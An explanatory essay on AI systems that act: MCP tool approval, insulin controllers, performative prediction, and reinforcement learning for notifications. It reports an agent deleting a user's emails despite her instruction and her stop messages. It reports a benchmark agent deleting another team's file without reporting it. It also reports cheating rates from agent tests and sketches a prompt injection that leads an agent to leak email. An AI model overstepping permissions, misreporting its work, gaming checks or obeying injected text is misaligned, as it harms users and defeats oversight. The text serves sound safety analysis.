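Developers can build this machinery separately for every application or use a shared standard, such as the widely used Model Context Protocol (MCP). In MCP, a program called a server offers tools, and an application that contains a language model connects to it as a client. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes the version dated July 28, 2026. That version is still current, since the project plans the next one for March 30, 2027, according to the Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for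 MCP* (2026).

The client mainly uses two requests. In response to `tools/list`, the server returns each available tool's name, description and input format. With `tools/call`, the client sends a tool's name and arguments, and the server runs the tool and returns the result. In the specification's example, a call to `get_weather` with the location "New York" returns 72°F and partly cloudy skies, and a call to issue a refund would use the same type of message.

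When a tool rejects a call, for example because a departure date is in the past, the specification recommends passing the error to the model so that it can correct the arguments and retry. This is useful for a mistyped date, but the model may also try again after a refusal, so a server needs limits that remain effective across repeated attempts.

The MCP specification recommends that there always be "a human in the loop with the ability to deny tool invocations". It also recommends that applications show which tools are available, indicate when a tool runs, and ask the user to confirm operations. These recommendations use the word SHOULD, which in technical standards marks a strong recommendation that developers may depart from for good reason. The protocol doesn't prescribe how to involve the user, so an application can use MCP without ever asking anyone for approval. The specification uses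 MUST, which marks a requirement, for server duties that don't need a person, namely validating inputs, controlling access, limiting the rate of calls and sanitizing outputs.

A server can also request confirmation itself. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project explains that, under the July release, a tool can answer a call with "input required" and a question for the user. The client then repeats the call with the answer attached. Before issuing a refund, a bank could use this to ask the customer which of two identical charges she means.

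Servers can attach hints to their tools to help applications decide when to ask, for instance that a tool only reads data or that its changes are destructive. If a tool has no hints, a client should assume that it may destroy something. In March, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers warned that a dishonest server can mark a tool as read-only and delete files anyway. They wrote that hints "aren't enforcement" and that guarantees require network controls or sandboxing (running software in a closed environment with restricted access).

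The same post explains why approving tools one by one can miss a danger that comes from combining them in one session. An agent that can search email may be harmless until it can also read web pages and send messages. An attacker can then hide an instruction in a web page. The model cannot reliably distinguish this instruction from the user's, so it may search the email and send private data to the attacker, even though each tool works as described.

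### From a glucose forecast to an insulin pump

An automated insulin system acts directly on a person's body. The wearer has a glucose sensor and an insulin pump, connected by software called a controller. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates these controllers under a rule, *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), which it published after reviewing Tandem Diabetes Care's product Control-IQ.

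The controller forecasts the wearer's glucose from sensor readings. Under the rule, those readings must come from a type of sensor that the FDA has cleared for this purpose, unless the agency accepts an alternative. According to Innolitics' *DEN190034*, a summary of the FDA's record on Control-IQ, the system can then increase, decrease or suspend basal insulin, the steady background supply. If it predicts that glucose will exceed a set threshold, it can also deliver a correction bolus, a single extra dose.

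The dose calculation turns the forecast into an amount of insulin. The FDA's rule prescribes no formula. In a simplified example, the threshold is 180 milligrams per deciliter, the forecast is 200, the target is 120, and one unit of insulin lowers this wearer's glucose by 40. The forecast exceeds the threshold, so the controller calculates a correction of (200 − 120) / 40 = 2 units.

The controller then sends a command to the pump, which delivers the insulin and confirms the delivery. The two devices have to authenticate each other and share information such as the battery level, the remaining insulin and any faults. The controller must also record its commands, the pump's confirmations, alarms, malfunctions and lost connections so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

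The manufacturer's design limits the dose. The FDA rule sets no maximum, but it requires the manufacturer to show that every hazard has an adequate control and that the controls work in the finished device. If the manufacturer in the example capped automatic corrections at 1.5 units, the pump would deliver 1.5 units instead of the 2 the formula gave, and it would still deliver 1.5 if a faulty sensor pushed the forecast to 400.

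A stricter limit removes a type of action. The FDA's *Product Classification* database has a separate category for controllers that can only suspend and resume insulin delivery. A wrong forecast can cause such a device to withhold insulin the wearer needs, but not to deliver an extra dose.

Manufacturers must also demonstrate that therapy stays safe while a connection is down and after it returns, and that the controller operates safely when it receives values outside the specified range. The rule lets them choose what the system falls back to in these cases. According to the FDA (2025) clearance documents for its algorithm, the Omnipod 5 system has a manual mode, in which the algorithm is off, and an automated mode, in which the algorithm uses recent sensor readings to control insulin delivery.

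No one approves the individual doses in automated mode. With the newer Control-IQ+, the wearer can enter meals, exercise and sleep times, but Innolitics describes the control logic as working without continuous human intervention. The FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) for an algorithm by Medtronic, another pump manufacturer, describes software with no user interface of its own. Its settings and alarms appear on the pump or in a phone app. To make up for the lack of human approval, the FDA requires clinical data, tests with users, training and validated controls before the product goes on sale.

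### Limits that work without an approver

Software that issues refunds or manages email can have similar limits. These limits restrict what a bad output can do, but they don't make the model's output more accurate.

Narrow credentials are the most basic of these limits. If the chatbot's key allows it to read payments but not refund them, a refund call fails no matter how the model words it. An MCP server can also tailor its tool list to the caller's credentials, so the model never receives descriptions of functions it isn't allowed to use. The server still has to check each call, because a caller may know a payment number without having a right to the payment. People don't always use such restrictions when they are available. GitHub, the code-hosting company, offers a read-only mode for its MCP tools, and about 17% of users turn it on, according to the Model Context Protocol maintainers.

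Spending and rate caps limit the total damage. If the bank allows at most ten refunds a day, of up to €50 each, the chatbot cannot pay out more than €500 a day, even if every refund is wrong. The customer with the camera would then need a human employee to get her €400. Caps depend on a reliable count, so it helps to keep the counter outside the model's reach. Since July, MCP has required requests sent over the web to carry the tool's name in a header, a label on the outside of the message. The Model Context Protocol project points out that a gateway can therefore count the calls to each tool without opening the messages.

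A preview lists planned changes, such as the files an agent is about to delete, before any of them happen. People usually read previews, but software can check them too, for example by rejecting any plan that would delete more than 20 messages at once.

Delays, like the holds on suspicious Pix transfers, leave time for further checks or for someone to intervene.

Only some actions can be undone. A mail program can keep deleted messages in a trash folder for a month, but a sent email can't be taken back, and neither can an injected dose of insulin. Repeating an action can also cause harm, even if the action is reversible. If the host sends a refund request, receives no answer and tries again, the customer may be refunded twice and get €800. MCP has a hint that marks a tool as safe to call twice with the same arguments. Without it, clients should assume that repeating the call is unsafe.

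Isolation limits what agents with broad access to a computer can do. James Wilson, an editor at the security news show *Risky Business*, told Krebs on Security (2026) that too many people install agents on their personal devices without isolating them. He recommends running agents in a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one) on a separate network with strict firewall rules. For unattended coding loops, Macedo similarly lists a closed environment without network access, credentials that work only on test systems, and a tight budget.

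### "Confirm before acting"

In February 2026, an AI agent called OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, without her permission. OpenClaw is an open-source program that connects a language model to a user's files, email and other services. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she asked it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to."

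The arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and its contents filled the model's context window, the limited amount of text the model can process at once. OpenClaw then compacted the conversation, replacing the earlier part with a shorter version. According to Yue, her instruction got lost in that process, and the agent started deleting. She called it a "rookie mistake". She had also removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but said she might have missed one. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that her post about the incident drew close to 10 million views.

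Yue's instruction was part of the text the model used to produce its next output, and while it was there, it made a request for permission more likely. The software between the model and the mailbox did not enforce the instruction, so when compaction removed it, the delete calls ran like any other call. Testing on the small inbox could not reveal this problem because a small inbox never triggered compaction.

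Her orders to stop had the same weakness. Krebs on Security describes screenshots in which she sends them to the agent by instant message, but they were more text for the model, and the deletions continued. She stopped the agent by running to the computer and ending its processes, which cut the connection to the mailbox regardless of what the model produced. Afterwards the agent apologized and saved another written instruction to its memory: "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute."

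An enforced gate sits in the software that executes the calls. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, begins with Yue's case and builds such a gate for MCP as a proxy, a program between the agent and the server that runs the tools. When the agent requests the list of tools, a language model in the proxy classifies each tool by its consequences, such as spending, sending or deleting. The user sets a rule for each consequence: allow, ask or never. The proxy then forwards each call, holds it for the user's decision or blocks it. If several rules apply, the proxy follows the strictest one. If the classification fails or is uncertain, it asks the user.

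A "never" rule for deletion would have stopped Yue's agent from deleting email even if it had forgotten every instruction, provided that the proxy had classified the tool correctly and the agent had no other route to the mailbox. With an "ask" rule, the outcome would have depended on how she answered the prompts. The classification is also a prediction and can be wrong. On 100 tools that Yan had not used to develop the classifier, its label for the main action agreed with human annotators 90% of the time, and its full set of action labels matched theirs 69% of the time. The classifier reads only a tool's description and input format, not the arguments of each call, so a rule about spending treats a €5 purchase and a €5,000 purchase alike.

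## Why can an accurate prediction lead to a harmful action?

Caps and permissions limit the damage from wrong outputs. But an action can also do harm when the output is right, because a prediction of what will happen doesn't show what a particular action would change.

The bank mostly avoids this problem. Blocking the camera payment doesn't affect whether someone has stolen the card, so the bank can decide using only the probability of fraud and the costs of its two possible mistakes. Liu and colleagues compare such decisions to deciding whether to carry an umbrella, an example from a 2015 paper by Kleinberg and colleagues. A rain forecast is enough for that decision because the umbrella doesn't affect the rain and its owner already knows what it does. But a doctor considering a drug has to know how the patient would do with it and without it, because the drug is meant to change the outcome.

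### Treating the patient at highest risk

Suppose a hospital has one place left in a program to prevent heart attacks, and two candidates.

| | Risk without treatment | Risk with treatment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| Patient B | 30% | 10% | 20 points |

A hospital that ranks patients by risk treats patient A instead of patient B. The treatment prevents 2 heart attacks among 100 patients like A and 20 among 100 patients like B. The risk estimates in this example are exactly right, so a better risk model would lead to the same choice.

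In statistical notation, Y(0) is a patient's outcome without the treatment and Y(1) is the outcome with it. A risk score of this kind estimates the average of Y(0) for patients with the same recorded characteristics. The treatment effect is the average of Y(1) − Y(0), which is −0.02 for A and −0.20 for B. This effect is harder to estimate than risk because nobody observes both outcomes for the same patient. Researchers can estimate it by assigning the treatment at random. They can also compare treated and untreated patients in old records, but the comparison works only if the records include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcomes.

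Sometimes the people at highest risk also benefit most from treatment. A treatment that removed all risk would lower a 60% risk by 60 points and a 30% risk by only 30. Liu and colleagues describe a Los Angeles County program that predicts who will become homeless and offers them cash. Ranking people by risk is good enough there if the cash works extremely well for almost everyone. In other programs, risk is a poor guide to who will benefit. One US program required people who were predicted to stay on unemployment benefits for a long time to attend job services, but a 2003 study by Black and colleagues found that the predicted length was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

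The hospital might still choose A because it believes the worst-off should come first. Liu and colleagues accept that this can be a good reason, but they want institutions to defend the choice on moral grounds instead of assuming it is also the most efficient.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

In 2012, Wisconsin's education department launched the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimates each public middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time. It labels students as low, moderate or high risk, and the department recommends that schools attend to the high-risk group first. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examines nearly a decade of the system's data.

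The system underestimated students' chances of graduating, but those with higher scores did graduate more often. About 97% of students labeled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group.

To find out whether the labels helped, the researchers compared students just above and just below a cutoff. These students had almost identical scores but different labels, so the cutoff worked like a natural experiment. Being labeled high-risk rather than moderate-risk raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6 points, so the data are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or slight harm. The estimate also applies only to students near the cutoff and may not hold for those at much higher risk.

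A label doesn't help a student unless somebody acts on it, and Perdomo, Britton and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and resources to do so. They also question whether individual scores were necessary. Graduation rates differed so much between schools that five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Within a school, test scores and other individual data added little. The researchers argue that choosing students by the characteristics of their schools and districts would have raised graduation rates at least as much, at lower cost. Juan Perdomo told the news site The Markup (2023) that this approach would also be "much more actionable". The result depends on how segregated Wisconsin's school districts are, and the researchers warn against applying it to places such as New York City.

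The ranking could also have done harm. Among students whose actual graduation rate was 80%, White students had scores of about 0.35 and non-White students about 0.6. A school that started with the lowest-scoring students would therefore have reached White students before equally at-risk non-White students. The study could not determine whether this widened the gap in graduation rates.

### Predictions that change their own outcomes

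If a dropout warning leads to help that keeps students in school, the prediction will look wrong afterwards. For example, if 100 students each have a 40% chance of dropping out and tutoring cuts this to 10%, about 10 will leave instead of the predicted 40. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) uses school warnings to show this conflict between forecasting outcomes and improving them.

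A prediction is self-negating if acting on it makes the predicted outcome less likely, and self-fulfilling if it makes that outcome more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. A high predicted risk of readmission may lead to follow-up care that keeps the patient out of the hospital. A high predicted risk of death may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies.

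Both are cases of performative prediction, in which predictions change the outcomes or data they are about through the actions they lead to. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the idea a mathematical form. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using the model θ. Ordinary machine learning assumes that this distribution is the same for every θ. The performative risk is the model's average error on the data that its own use produces:

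PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(Z; θ) ], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Z is a case and its outcome, and ℓ is the loss, a measure of error such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. The parameters appear twice because a new model changes both the predictions and the data.

Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining, which means fitting a new model to the data that appeared while the old one was in use. A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

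Suppose a navigation app predicts congestion on a bypass, on a scale from 0 to 1. The more congestion it predicts, the fewer drivers take the bypass:

outcome = 0.8 − 0.5 × prediction

If the app first predicts 0, drivers crowd onto the bypass and congestion reaches 0.8. The retrained model predicts 0.8, so many drivers stay away and congestion falls to 0.4. Further rounds give congestion of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.55, and the predictions settle near 0.533. This is the value at which the prediction equals the outcome, found by solving p = 0.8 − 0.5p to get p = 0.8 / 1.5.

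Economists had already studied whether such a point exists. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered him in 1954, according to *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023). They showed that some published forecast will come true as long as the outcome varies continuously with the forecast.

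Retraining doesn't always find this point. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the parameters. γ measures how strongly the loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change. For squared error in the bypass example, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. The sensitivity is 0.5, so each round of retraining halves the distance to 0.533.

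If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. With the rule outcome = 0.8 − prediction, the sensitivity is 1 and retraining from 0 alternates between 0.8 and 0 forever, although a prediction of 0.4 would be stable. There may also be no stable prediction. If the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise, no prediction matches the outcome it produces. A decision threshold can create such a jump, for example if a school tutors only students whose predicted risk is above 50%.

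### Stable predictions and better ones

A stable model can be far from the best one, even when accuracy is the only goal. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues describe a bank that charges higher interest to borrowers with a higher predicted risk of default, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose the probability of default is

0.2 + 0.5 × predicted risk

Retraining from an initial prediction of 0 gives predictions of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35, which approach 0.4. At 0.4 the model is perfectly calibrated, because 40 of every 100 borrowers default. If the bank had predicted 0 and charged the lowest rate, 20 would have defaulted. A prediction of 0 is too low, but its average squared error is 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the stable prediction of 0.4. Predicting 0 is the performative optimum because lower interest rates make the borrowers' behavior more predictable.

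The bank's data would not reveal this, because at the stable point every new batch of loans confirms the 40% estimate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such points to echo chambers. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that anyone can check a model's stability on the data it produces, but checking whether it is optimal means comparing it with every other possible model on the data each would produce. Stable and optimal models are guaranteed to be close only under further conditions, including low sensitivity relative to the curvature of the loss.

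Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write that a model can reduce performative risk by learning the existing pattern or by steering people toward outcomes that are easier to predict. In the loan example, steering happened to help borrowers, but a video platform could reduce its error by making its users' tastes more uniform. The loss function measures prediction error, not whether the outcomes are good for anyone.

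Kim and Perdomo therefore let the objective vary. Their model estimates the probability of an outcome for each combination of person and decision, so a school could use it to find either the most accurate forecast or the decision most likely to lead to graduation. They prove that ordinary supervised learning methods can train such a model if the training data come from randomly assigned decisions. The hospital needed the same kind of evidence to choose between patients A and B. The method assumes that a decision about a person affects only that person's outcome, and it doesn't cover people who change their behavior to get a better score.

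### Accurate after deployment, and harmful

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a harmful prediction model can pass the check many hospitals would use, which is to measure its accuracy again once doctors are using it. In the paper's hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give fewer end-stage cancer patients radiotherapy because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumor grows, and gives radiotherapy only to the patients predicted to live longest. Those patients have slow-growing tumors, but fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who would benefit more.

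To see why the model still looks good, suppose there are 100 patients of each type and the hospital used to treat them all.

| Tumor | Survived when everyone had radiotherapy | Survive under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 (still treated) |
| Fast-growing | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 (no longer treated) |

The rule leads to 20 more deaths. The AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks patients, is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the untreated patients were those the model had already ranked lower.

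A calibration check would detect a change, since the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors and only 30% survived. However, the usual response is to retrain the model, which then correctly predicts 30%. The new model is performatively stable and well calibrated on current data, but it is still harmful because the hospital continues to withhold the treatment.

A model can be well calibrated both before and after deployment without being useful. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, such a model cannot have improved anyone's outcome, because the hospital either treats patients as it did before or has changed treatment only where treatment makes no difference.

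A drop in accuracy can be good news. If a hospital starts giving an effective drug to patients at high risk of a heart attack, they have fewer heart attacks, and the difference between them and low-risk patients shrinks. The AUC falls because the drug works, and a hospital that withdrew the model for this reason would harm its patients. The meaning of a change in AUC depends on whom the hospital treated before:

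| New rule | Earlier practice | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat only high-risk patients | Treated nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Treat only high-risk patients | Treated everybody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat only low-risk patients | Treated nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat only low-risk patients | Treated everybody | Harmful | Beneficial |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues derived this table for a model with a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. Real practice is rarely that uniform, so a hospital could not rely on the table alone. In their simulations, harmful models kept or improved their AUC across a range of ordinary treatment effects, so the problem can arise without an extreme case.

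### Does accuracy justify a decision?

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that predictive accuracy is not enough to justify decisions about people. It defines predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a person's future outcome and making a decision about them based on that prediction. Examples include predicting reoffending to decide on bail and job performance to decide on hiring. The bank's fraud model arguably falls outside this definition, because a payment is already either fraudulent or legitimate when it arrives.

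Developers promise that these systems are accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues raise seven objections, which they say undermine those promises:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, as with patients A and B.
- The model predicts something measurable, such as arrests, in place of what matters, such as crimes.
- The people it scores differ from those in its training data. Some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, a US pretrial tool, have less than a tenth of the violent reoffending found in its training data, so its thresholds lead to too much detention.
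- Social outcomes are hard to predict. A simple model with two inputs nearly matched COMPAS, a commercial reoffending tool with access to 137.
- Error rates differ between groups, and adjusting the algorithm cannot remove the causes.
- People cannot effectively challenge a decision they don't understand.
- People change their behavior to improve their scores.

The researchers then examined eight widely used systems and found at least partial evidence for every objection to every system. Partial evidence includes evidence from similar systems and the researchers' own reasoning, so the 56 findings are not equally strong.

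Many of these flaws have remedies, but the remedies remove much of the systems' appeal. A lender could run an experiment to learn how its interest rates affect defaults, but it might wait years for the results and couldn't assume that they apply elsewhere. An employer could explain its rejections and hear appeals, but this would take up the staff time that automation was supposed to save. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to justify each system before anyone uses it, instead of leaving critics to prove harm afterwards. They accept that low-stakes uses, such as choosing who sees a travel advertisement, need less justification. They called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate" in their February 2023 draft, while in the abstract of the 2024 journal version they argue that it fails "on its own terms".

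The main counterargument is that a flawed model may still be better than the process it replaces. Johnson and Zhang made this case in 2022, before *Against Predictive Optimization* appeared, and called the alternative process the "bureaucratic counterfactual". Without a model, an agency typically prioritizes broad categories of people, such as households below an income limit. The goals behind these categories are often vague, organized groups can lobby for inclusion, and agencies rarely test whether the rules work. In a bail hearing, the alternative is the judge's discretion, which can be inconsistent and biased. Many of the seven objections also apply to the judge, who has to guess what a defendant will do and may misjudge what detention will change.

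Wang and colleagues reply that agencies could test their rules, and that simple formulas that staff can calculate by hand are often about as accurate as machine learning. Where nobody can predict success well, they suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. They also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse.

It is fair to compare a model with existing practice, so flaws alone are not enough reason for an agency to drop a model. But accuracy is not enough to justify using it. The hospital's radiotherapy model could predict survival better than any doctor and still lead to more deaths than the old practice of treating everyone. To defend a model by comparison, an agency needs to know how people fare with and without it.

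### Testing the model as an intervention

In a 2025 working paper, Liu and colleagues propose evaluating a predictive system as a change in policy. Their setup includes the prediction, the decision somebody makes with it and the outcome that follows, whereas a standard accuracy test only compares predictions with recorded outcomes. An institution should first decide what it wants to improve, then compare the model with other ways to spend the same money.

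For medical models, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomized trial, which gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others. Researchers compare the average outcomes of all the patients in each group. In the radiotherapy example, 60% of patients would survive without the model and 50% with it, so the trial would reveal harm that the AUC did not show. Comparing survival before and after the model's introduction is less reliable because other things may have changed at the same time. Liu and colleagues describe this difficulty with pretrial risk scores. New Jersey's use of pretrial detention fell sharply after it adopted them, but such tools often arrive with wider reforms, which makes their own effect hard to isolate.

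Trials of programs that combine predictions with help for students have had mixed results. In a six-year randomized trial of an advising program that used student data at Georgia State University, graduation rose by 7 percentage points, a combined effect of the advice and the predictions. An earlier trial, reviewed by Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, tested a school warning system in 73 Midwestern schools. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly in the schools with the system, but the researchers found no effect on suspensions or low grades.

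An agency that wants to reach more people in need can also weigh improving its model against screening more people. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares these options. Suppose an employment office wants to find the worst-off 20% of jobseekers, can screen 20% of all jobseekers, and has a model that explains 25% of the variation in outcomes. Under the paper's simplest statistical model, the office finds about 44% of the worst-off group. Raising the explained variation to 45% would increase this to about 54%, while screening 40% of jobseekers would increase it to about 69%. The better choice depends on what each improvement costs. The researchers found a similar pattern in data on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers, where better prediction mattered most when a model explained almost none or almost all of the variation.

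Even a model that predicts treatment effects can fail as an intervention. Liu and colleagues cite a large 2009 pilot study in which randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool that recommended the job program with the best estimated effect for each client, but they largely ignored it.

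## How does an automated predictor differ from a system trained to act?

The hospital's survival model learned from records of past patients, and its training did not depend on what doctors did with its forecasts. Reinforcement learning instead trains a system on the results of its own actions, which changes how the system tends to fail and where people can correct it.

### Two training objectives

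Training a predictor means searching for the parameters θ that

minimize E[ ℓ(f_θ(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from D

Here x is the input, such as facts about a phone user and a message she might receive. The outcome y is 1 if she opened the message and 0 if she didn't. The model's prediction is f_θ(x). As before, ℓ is the loss and E is an average, taken here over the distribution D that the examples come from. In practice, developers average over a stored set of examples.

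Training a system to act means searching for the policy π that

maximizes E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], with aₜ = π(sₜ) and sₜ₊₁ drawn from P(sₜ, aₜ)

The state sₜ is the information available at step t, such as which messages the user has recently opened. The policy is the rule that picks an action aₜ in each state, and the reward rₜ is a number the developers assign to the result. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward received now. P describes how the next state depends on the current state and action.

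In the first objective, D does not depend on the parameters, so the only way to reduce the loss is to match the outcomes better. In the second, actions affect later states, so a policy can also increase its reward by bringing about states where rewards are easier to get.

For some tasks the distinction makes no difference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning adds nothing over an ordinary predictive score if nothing in the current state helps predict the next one. Card payments from unrelated customers nearly meet this condition, because blocking one person's camera purchase hardly affects the next person's payment.

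### Notifications chosen both ways

Phone notifications are different because each one can change how the user responds to the next. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (2022), frequent and intrusive messages can bring people back to a service within hours but lead them to turn notifications off in the long run.

Suppose a news app trains a model on past notifications, each labeled "opened" or "ignored", and sends a new one to a user if the predicted probability that they will open it exceeds 0.1. Tonight's story scores 0.12 for one user, so the app sends it.

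Now suppose a second system earns one point for each visit she makes over 30 days. With notifications on, she will make 10 more visits in that time than with them off. Sending tonight's story carries a 2% risk that she turns them off. Let Q stand for the total expected reward from an action, assuming the best choices afterwards. Ignoring discounting and the visits she would make anyway,

Q(send) = 0.12 + 0.98 × 10 = 9.92

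Q(hold) = 10

The second system does not send the story. For this user, it would send only stories with a click probability above 0.2. For someone whose notifications bring 3 extra visits, the break-even point is 0.06, so the system would send some stories that the first app would not.

The 2% risk plays no part in training the click model. If she opens the story and turns off notifications a minute later, the label is still "opened" and the model's error is the same. A developer could train another model to predict opt-outs and write a rule that weighs them against clicks, but then a person has accounted for the later effects. The second system learns about those effects from the reward, and only this system is directly trained to change what the user does later. The same training would favor messages that get her into the habit of checking her phone, whether or not she is glad to have it.

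### What happened at Twitter and Facebook

Twitter compared the two approaches on real users. O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Should I send this notification?*, point out that if γ is 0, the best policy is to send everything, because nobody can open a notification that was never sent. People therefore add a threshold, such as 0.1, to account for future annoyance. Twitter's staff had set a different threshold for each of six types of user by testing values in experiments.

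For the new policy, the researchers used old logs to estimate how a user's chance of opening a notification changes after she has opened or ignored several in a row. They then calculated the value of sending a notification by adding the values of the two possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If she opens it, the outcome is worth the value of that open plus the discounted value of a longer run of opens. If she ignores it, the outcome is worth the discounted value of a longer run of ignored messages. Comparing the total with the value of not sending gives the minimum click probability that justifies sending, for each user type and run length. The finished policy is a table of these thresholds, applied to the same click prediction as before.

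The researchers could not tell from the logs how much of this pattern the notifications had caused. Somebody who ignores everything on weekdays and opens everything on weekends would produce the same runs without any change in her trust. The researchers therefore assumed that only a fraction, κ, of the pattern was causal, and tested several values of κ for 33 days. They reported the results relative to the old thresholds.

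| Policy | Notifications sent | Open rate | Daily active users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything | +16.8% | −12.0% | +0.41% |
| Long-term policy, κ = 0.2 | −5.8% | +8.0% | +0.20% |
| Long-term policy, κ = 0.4 | −13.1% | +14.5% | −0.34% |
| Long-term policy, κ = 0.6 | −12.7% | +14.7% | −0.22% |

O'Brien and colleagues preferred κ = 0.2 because it improved all of these measures, but sending everything brought in more daily users. The groups had different daily limits on notifications, which may explain part of the difference between the policies. The number of users who could still receive notifications did not change significantly under any policy, so the experiment neither confirmed nor ruled out an effect on opt-outs.

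Facebook's older notification system combined several predicted probabilities, such as the chance of a click, into a weighted score. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes a replacement that uses a neural network to estimate Q(send) and Q(drop), the values of sending and dropping a notification, and sends it if Q(send) exceeds Q(drop) by enough. The reward counts interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification sent. Facebook retrained the network daily on data from the people it served, and sometimes had it try other actions to learn their effects. In a live experiment, the new system at first performed about as well as the old one, then outperformed it as it learned from its own results.

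Facebook's policy fully fits the definition of a system trained to act, but Twitter's fits it only partly because it was trained on logs that other policies had produced.

### How each kind fails

Predictors often fail because they learn a correlation that doesn't hold once somebody acts on it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, cite a model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. The records were accurate, but those patients had done well because they received more aggressive care. If a hospital treated them less aggressively because of the low score, the score would no longer be accurate. Predictors also fail when the data shift. The same paper mentions a crash-prediction model that is trained on summer driving and then used in snow.

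A system trained to act can have both problems, because it also relies on estimates. It can also exploit its reward, which is called reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. For example, the news app's second system might learn to send alerts that users can clear only by opening the app. Visits and the reward would rise, though nobody would have read more news. A trained system may also reach the intended goal by unwanted means, such as breaking a rule that the reward left out.

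Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup launched in December 2026, measures how often current AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it averages the share of runs that involve cheating across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that programmers reuse. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

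| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little because the confidence intervals are wide. According to Faisal, the one for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom rows, however, is far too large to be noise. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

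The UK government's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus, over 475 runs each. The tasks involved cybersecurity, and the institute counted as cheating any action outside a task's scope that served as a shortcut, so the figures aren't comparable with Gray Swan's. CyberScoop reports that more capable models were no more likely to cheat, and that the researchers suspect training and alignment techniques explain the behavior instead.

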